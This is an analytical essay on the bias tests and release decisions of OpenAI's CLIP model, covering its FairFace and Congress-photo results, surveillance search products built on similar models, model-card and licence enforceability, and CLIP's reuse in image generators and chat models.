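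Axis, another camera company, uses a model that works the same way, though it doesn't identify the model as CLIP. Axis' *Free-text search* (2026) describes an open-source model with more than 2.5 billion parameters, trained on billions of image-text pairs and then adjusted by Axis for surveillance footage. Axis also sells searches with fixed categories, which it describes as highly precise but unable to find types of object that weren't defined in advance. This fits the view in the CLIP paper that general models would be most useful where no specialised tool existed.

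Axis blocks searches that mention ethnicity, religion, emotions or negative judgements such as "criminal", which was one of the labels in the 2021 bias test. It also logs every search so that administrators can look for misuse.

Flock Safety, which supplies licence-plate cameras to US police, offers a similar search function, but there is no published account of the model behind it. The company's *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example search. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have used the tool at least hundreds of times to look for particular people, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras. It also reports that some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, Flock blocks some terms related to race,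 ethnicity and religion. The searches that mentioned race may predate the blocks, or the blocks may miss some searches. Flock's tool shows that police want this kind of search, but it can't count as a use of CLIP unless the company discloses the model.

Newer models that combine vision with a full language model have made such monitoring even cheaper. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) put the cost of having Google's Gemini analyse video at roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, watching one camera around the clock would cost about $880 a year. Stanley warned that people could ask for an alert whenever a Black man entered a neighbourhood or someone behaved "suspiciously". These systems were still unreliable. When the surveillance research firm IPVM tested one company's product, some results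 were very impressive and others were very bad.

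## How the authors framed the risks and restricted the model's use

The broader-impacts section of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* opens by describing how a person could use CLIP to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, or to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. The authors think AI may be unfit for the second task. Both tasks take a few typed words and no retraining. The authors call this "roll your own classifier" and base most of their claims about risk on it.

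### The choice of labels

A user can give CLIP any label, however unsuitable, and still get an answer. The CLIP paper therefore counts class design as a source of bias, alongside the training data and the algorithm.

The paper's main evidence is that adding the label "child" removed nearly all the harmful labels from photos of small children. This is good evidence that a missing label can do a lot of damage, but weaker evidence about people the list already described. The original list had separate labels for Black men and Black women, and CLIP still gave 14.4% of Black faces a non-human label.

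### Accuracy and fairness

The authors also ran ordinary accuracy tests on FairFace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe trained on CLIP's image features, and the model that FairFace's creators built.

| | Race: White faces | Race: all others | Gender: White faces | Gender: all others | Age: White faces | Age: all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
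| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.3 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 93.4 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| FairFace's model | 93.7 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 59.7 | 60.7 |

Zero-shot CLIP classified gender correctly for more than 95% of the faces in every race group. When classifying the race of White faces, it scored 35 points lower than the probe. The image encoder had evidently picked up the information about race, but CLIP lost it when matching faces to written labels.

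CLIP correctly classified the gender of 96.7% of Black faces, but when it had seven more labels to choose from, it classified about one in seven Black faces as an animal or an ape. No gender benchmark would have revealed these errors, and the gender scores alone would have made CLIP seem fairly even-handed.

The CLIP paper extends its argument to systems that make no such mistakes. A company might point to good results on underrepresented groups to justify face recognition, and then use it in ways that burden those groups more. Suppose a system wrongly matches one face in 1,000 in every group. If the police scan 10,000 faces a day in one neighbourhood and 1,000 in another, the first will have ten false matches a day and the second only one, an unfairness that comes entirely from where the cameras are.

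The authors say that they used FairFace's race and gender categories so they could compare their results with earlier work, and that they don't endorse sorting people this way in real products.

### The Congress photos and "sufficiently" safe behaviour

Users of a system like CLIP also choose a threshold, the lowest probability at which the system displays a label. The CLIP paper studied this choice using photos of members of the US Congress, following a 2020 study by Schwemmer and colleagues that had found gender bias in Google's image-labelling service. CLIP identified every member's gender correctly, perhaps because the portraits were sharp and well centred. The authors then gave CLIP 300 occupations as possible labels and compared thresholds of 4% and 0.5%.

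With a label-probability threshold of 4%, CLIP's most probable labels for images of both male and female members of Congress included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

CLIP's probabilities for a photo add up to 100%, so at most 25 labels can reach 4%, but as many as 200 can reach 0.5%. If CLIP spread its probability evenly over the 300 occupations, each would get 0.33%, so a label needs only one and a half times that to pass the 0.5% threshold. The authors don't report how many women got "nanny", so the result shows that the association exists but little about how strong it is.

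They also tried a list of all the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the same photos. CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and, more surprisingly, "judge". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, the distinctive labels for men became "suit", "tie" and "necktie". Words like "executive" now appeared for both sexes, but the words describing women's looks remained uncommon for men.

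The authors ask what "sufficiently" safe behaviour would mean if such associations remain below the threshold, and they leave the question open. The answer must depend on the product. A program that prints the most probable label under each portrait would seldom print "nanny". But a search tool ranks photos by how well they match the user's query, so someone who searched these portraits for "nanny" would get the closest matches, however poor, and those would probably be photos of women.

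### Outside testing and the meaning of "better"

No developer could repeat these tests for every list and threshold, so the authors asked other researchers to help map what models like CLIP do well and badly. They hoped this would reveal useful applications early, as well as sensitive ones where policymakers might need to intervene. They add in a footnote that a model can be unfit for a task because it performs badly or because nobody should use AI for that task.

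Outsiders found weaknesses that the original tests, which used face photos and portraits of politicians, could not have shown. The University of Michigan's *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives* (2023) reports that CLIP performs poorly on images of low-income and non-Western ways of life.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, the August 2021 follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues used the bias results to question what people mean by a "better" model. A benchmark scores a model on a task chosen in advance. That is roughly the task people will use a fixed-category classifier for, but CLIP's users choose their tasks later, so a benchmark misses most of its uses. Calling the more accurate of two models "better" is therefore wrong, they wrote, "and potentially dangerously so", as VentureBeat quoted them. They wanted "better" to also account for a model's likely uses and the people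 who interact with it.

This is a convincing criticism of leaderboards, but it doesn't provide another way to rank models. In tests by Hazirbas and colleagues, BLIP-2 gave harmful results for fewer people than CLIP did in both the darkest-skinned and lightest-skinned groups, but the ratio between the two groups was about twice as large for BLIP-2. Someone who cares more about equal treatment than about the total number of harmful results may therefore still prefer CLIP.

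The press treated the paper mostly as a discovery of bias, although the main figures had been public since February. VentureBeat called it an OpenAI audit, and Biometric Update likewise referred to the researchers as auditors in *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*. VentureBeat reported the arguments about "better" models and badly chosen labels, but left out the "child" experiment, the best evidence for the argument about labels. It also warned that biased anti-shoplifting cameras could misidentify darker-skinned people more often, but its text did not mention that White faces had received the most crime-related labels.

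### The model card and the licence

OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model) with a *Model Card*, a document on their proper use. The card, dated January 2021, names AI researchers as the main intended users. It puts every deployed use, commercial or not, "currently" out of scope. OpenAI recommends thorough testing first even for image search that isn't deployed, using the relevant kind of images and a fixed list of labels.

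OpenAI restricts surveillance and facial recognition more strictly, calling these uses "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model". But it justifies this by saying that such uses "can be premature currently", since there are no testing norms or checks to ensure fair use. That reason would no longer apply once good norms existed. A permanent ban would need another argument, for example that cheap surveillance is dangerous even when it is accurate and well tested.

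The paper describes the training data as unfiltered, but OpenAI states in the card that the crawl covered only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images.

The accuracy figures in the model card could mislead a user. The card gives about 93% for race and 63% for age, and between 96.5% and 98.4% for gender. These match the paper's linear probe results, but the card doesn't identify them as such. Someone who downloads CLIP and types in race labels is using it zero-shot, and may get much worse results for White faces.

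The licence is much more permissive than the model card. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the CLIP repository under the MIT licence. A copy of the licence posted by the user chencws on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, allows anyone to use, change and sell the software "without restriction". The code downloads the weights automatically, without requiring users to accept any terms.

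It is slightly unclear whether the licence covers the weights as well as the code. Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no separate licence statement for the weights, and the company marked its own copy "unknown". Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, tells customers on its *OpenAI CLIP* page that they need no commercial licence to deploy the model.

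CLIP's model card almost certainly doesn't bind anyone. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that cards supply information, and that restrictions on use are generally unenforceable unless the developer writes them into binding terms. American courts have been sceptical even of terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice. Permissive licences such as MIT also grant broad rights that conflict with any list of forbidden uses. CLIP is typical in having a card but no acceptable-use policy. Of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 99.6% had a model card but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

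OpenAI could have restricted CLIP's use in other ways. It had offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could cut off a customer. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) had also proposed licences that forbid particular uses, and gave large-scale surveillance as an example. About 40,000 repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). They included Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP to interpret users' requests.

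A restrictive licence might not have achieved much, however. Contractor and colleagues point out that the owner has to detect violations and go to court over them, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers model weights. Outside researchers also trained their own versions of CLIP from the published method, and OpenAI's licence wouldn't have applied to those. Keeping the model on OpenAI's servers would have given the company more control, but it would have limited the outside testing that the authors wanted. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internals, compare its versions and repeat a test years later without asking permission.

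### Askell's essay on what a harm can justify

On 14 December 2020, three weeks before OpenAI announced CLIP, Askell published an essay on her blog titled *In AI ethics, "bad" isn't good enough*. The essay doesn't mention CLIP. It discusses how far a finding of harm can settle what to do, using the philosophical concept of a pro tanto reason, one that counts for or against an action but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a dog's fear of the vet is a pro tanto reason not to take it there, but the dog's health may be a good enough reason to go anyway.

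Askell's longer example is an operation that leaves painful stitches. A surgeon could reduce the pain by not operating, giving stronger painkillers or making a smaller cut. But the patient needs the operation, the painkillers are addictive, and smaller cuts are associated with worse outcomes. The patients who do best have larger cuts and fewer painkillers, so the surgeon ought to do things that increase the pain. Askell argues that bias in an AI system is likewise a reason to fix it, study it further, delay the system's deployment or train later systems differently. Bias alone doesn't establish that anyone did wrong or that the developer should withhold the system.

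By this standard, the harmful labels in the FairFace test gave OpenAI a reason for each of those responses but couldn't determine which was right. To decide whether to release CLIP, OpenAI would also have needed to estimate how often people would write lists of labels like the one in the test, what good the model would do, and what people would use without it. The CLIP paper estimates none of these. Its findings support the model card's requirement for testing before each use, because the results changed so much with the labels. A ban on surveillance "regardless of performance" doesn't depend on any test score, so the findings can't support it.

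In the surgery example, the patient who suffers the stitches also gets well, but CLIP can harm one person while benefiting another. If a shop uses CLIP to search its camera footage, the shop benefits, and the person the model labels "thief" may get nothing. Askell's principle still applies, but it is harder to justify harm to one person by someone else's convenience.

*Evaluating CLIP* cites Ben Green's essay *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019). Green criticises computer scientists who try to do "social good" without defining it and assume that any technical improvement is a step forward. He wants them to state their political commitments and consider the long-term effects of improvements. On this view, the drop in harmful labels after the authors added a "child" category isn't clearly progress, because a less offensive face classifier may be easier to sell to the police.

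Green and Askell disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Both object to judging a whole system by a single effect, whether a harm in Askell's case or a benefit in Green's. Green also asks who gets to decide what counts as good, which Askell's essay doesn't address. The CLIP paper comes close to this issue when it questions whether anyone should classify people by their faces at all.

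### CLIP inside other systems

Five years after the model card put deployment out of scope, CLIP was very widely used. A Hugging Face listing from April 2026 shows 28.8 million downloads of the ViT-L/14 version, and the model's page showed 6.4 million for a single month that summer. These figures include automated downloads, so they don't measure the number of users.

Much of this use involves no list of labels. Stable Diffusion runs a user's request through CLIP's text encoder and generates a picture from the result. The University of Michigan says OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, also uses CLIP. The builders of the LAION datasets used CLIP to decide which captioned images to keep. LLaVA, an open chat model from 2023, processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder and passes the output to a language model.

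The authors foresaw some of CLIP's later uses. They expected it to be good at image search, and warned of applications that were "hard for us to envision today". Their review of related work looked forward to combining CLIP with models that answer questions about pictures, which is roughly what LLaVA does. But the broader-impacts section doesn't discuss the risks of such combinations, and it doesn't mention image generators or the filtering of training data.

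*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) describes a lack of imagination as a key obstacle to anticipating harm. That may explain why the CLIP paper omits data filtering, but not why it omits image generators, since OpenAI announced the first DALL-E on the same day as CLIP and used CLIP to choose the best of DALL-E's pictures.

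Advice about class design doesn't help much in these systems. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a picture of a criminal can't add a label to make CLIP's associations less harmful. The builder of a dataset filter chooses a threshold, so the lesson of the Congress photos still applies, but the people in the pictures and the users of later models can't influence that choice. LAION lists guiding image generators among the uses of one of its own CLIP models, but also repeats OpenAI's statement that any deployed use is out of scope.

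This strengthens the objection that the emphasis on class design shifts responsibility from the developer to the user. Developers choose the training data and the model's size, and these choices can change the results even when the user's labels stay the same. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024) reports that for smaller CLIP-type models, moving from 400 million to 2 billion training samples cut the probability of a "criminal" label by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. In the tests by Birhane and colleagues, a similar increase in a larger model sharply raised the rate for Black men.

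The CLIP paper does not place responsibility for bias on users alone. The authors list training data and model architecture among the decisions that affect bias, and write that people who design and develop AI systems "have considerable power". They also had good reason to stress labels, because OpenAI could not have tested every list in advance, and only the user knows which labels a product will offer and what will happen to a person who gets the wrong one.

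This reply defends the paper's argument better than it defends the release. The authors were right to tell users that they can test their own labels, but only OpenAI could retrain the model on different data, and it kept the data private. OpenAI found that CLIP gave a non-human label to about one Black face in seven, and a non-human or crime-related label to about a third of the photos of children under ten. It released the model anyway with a warning, which the licence did not enforce.
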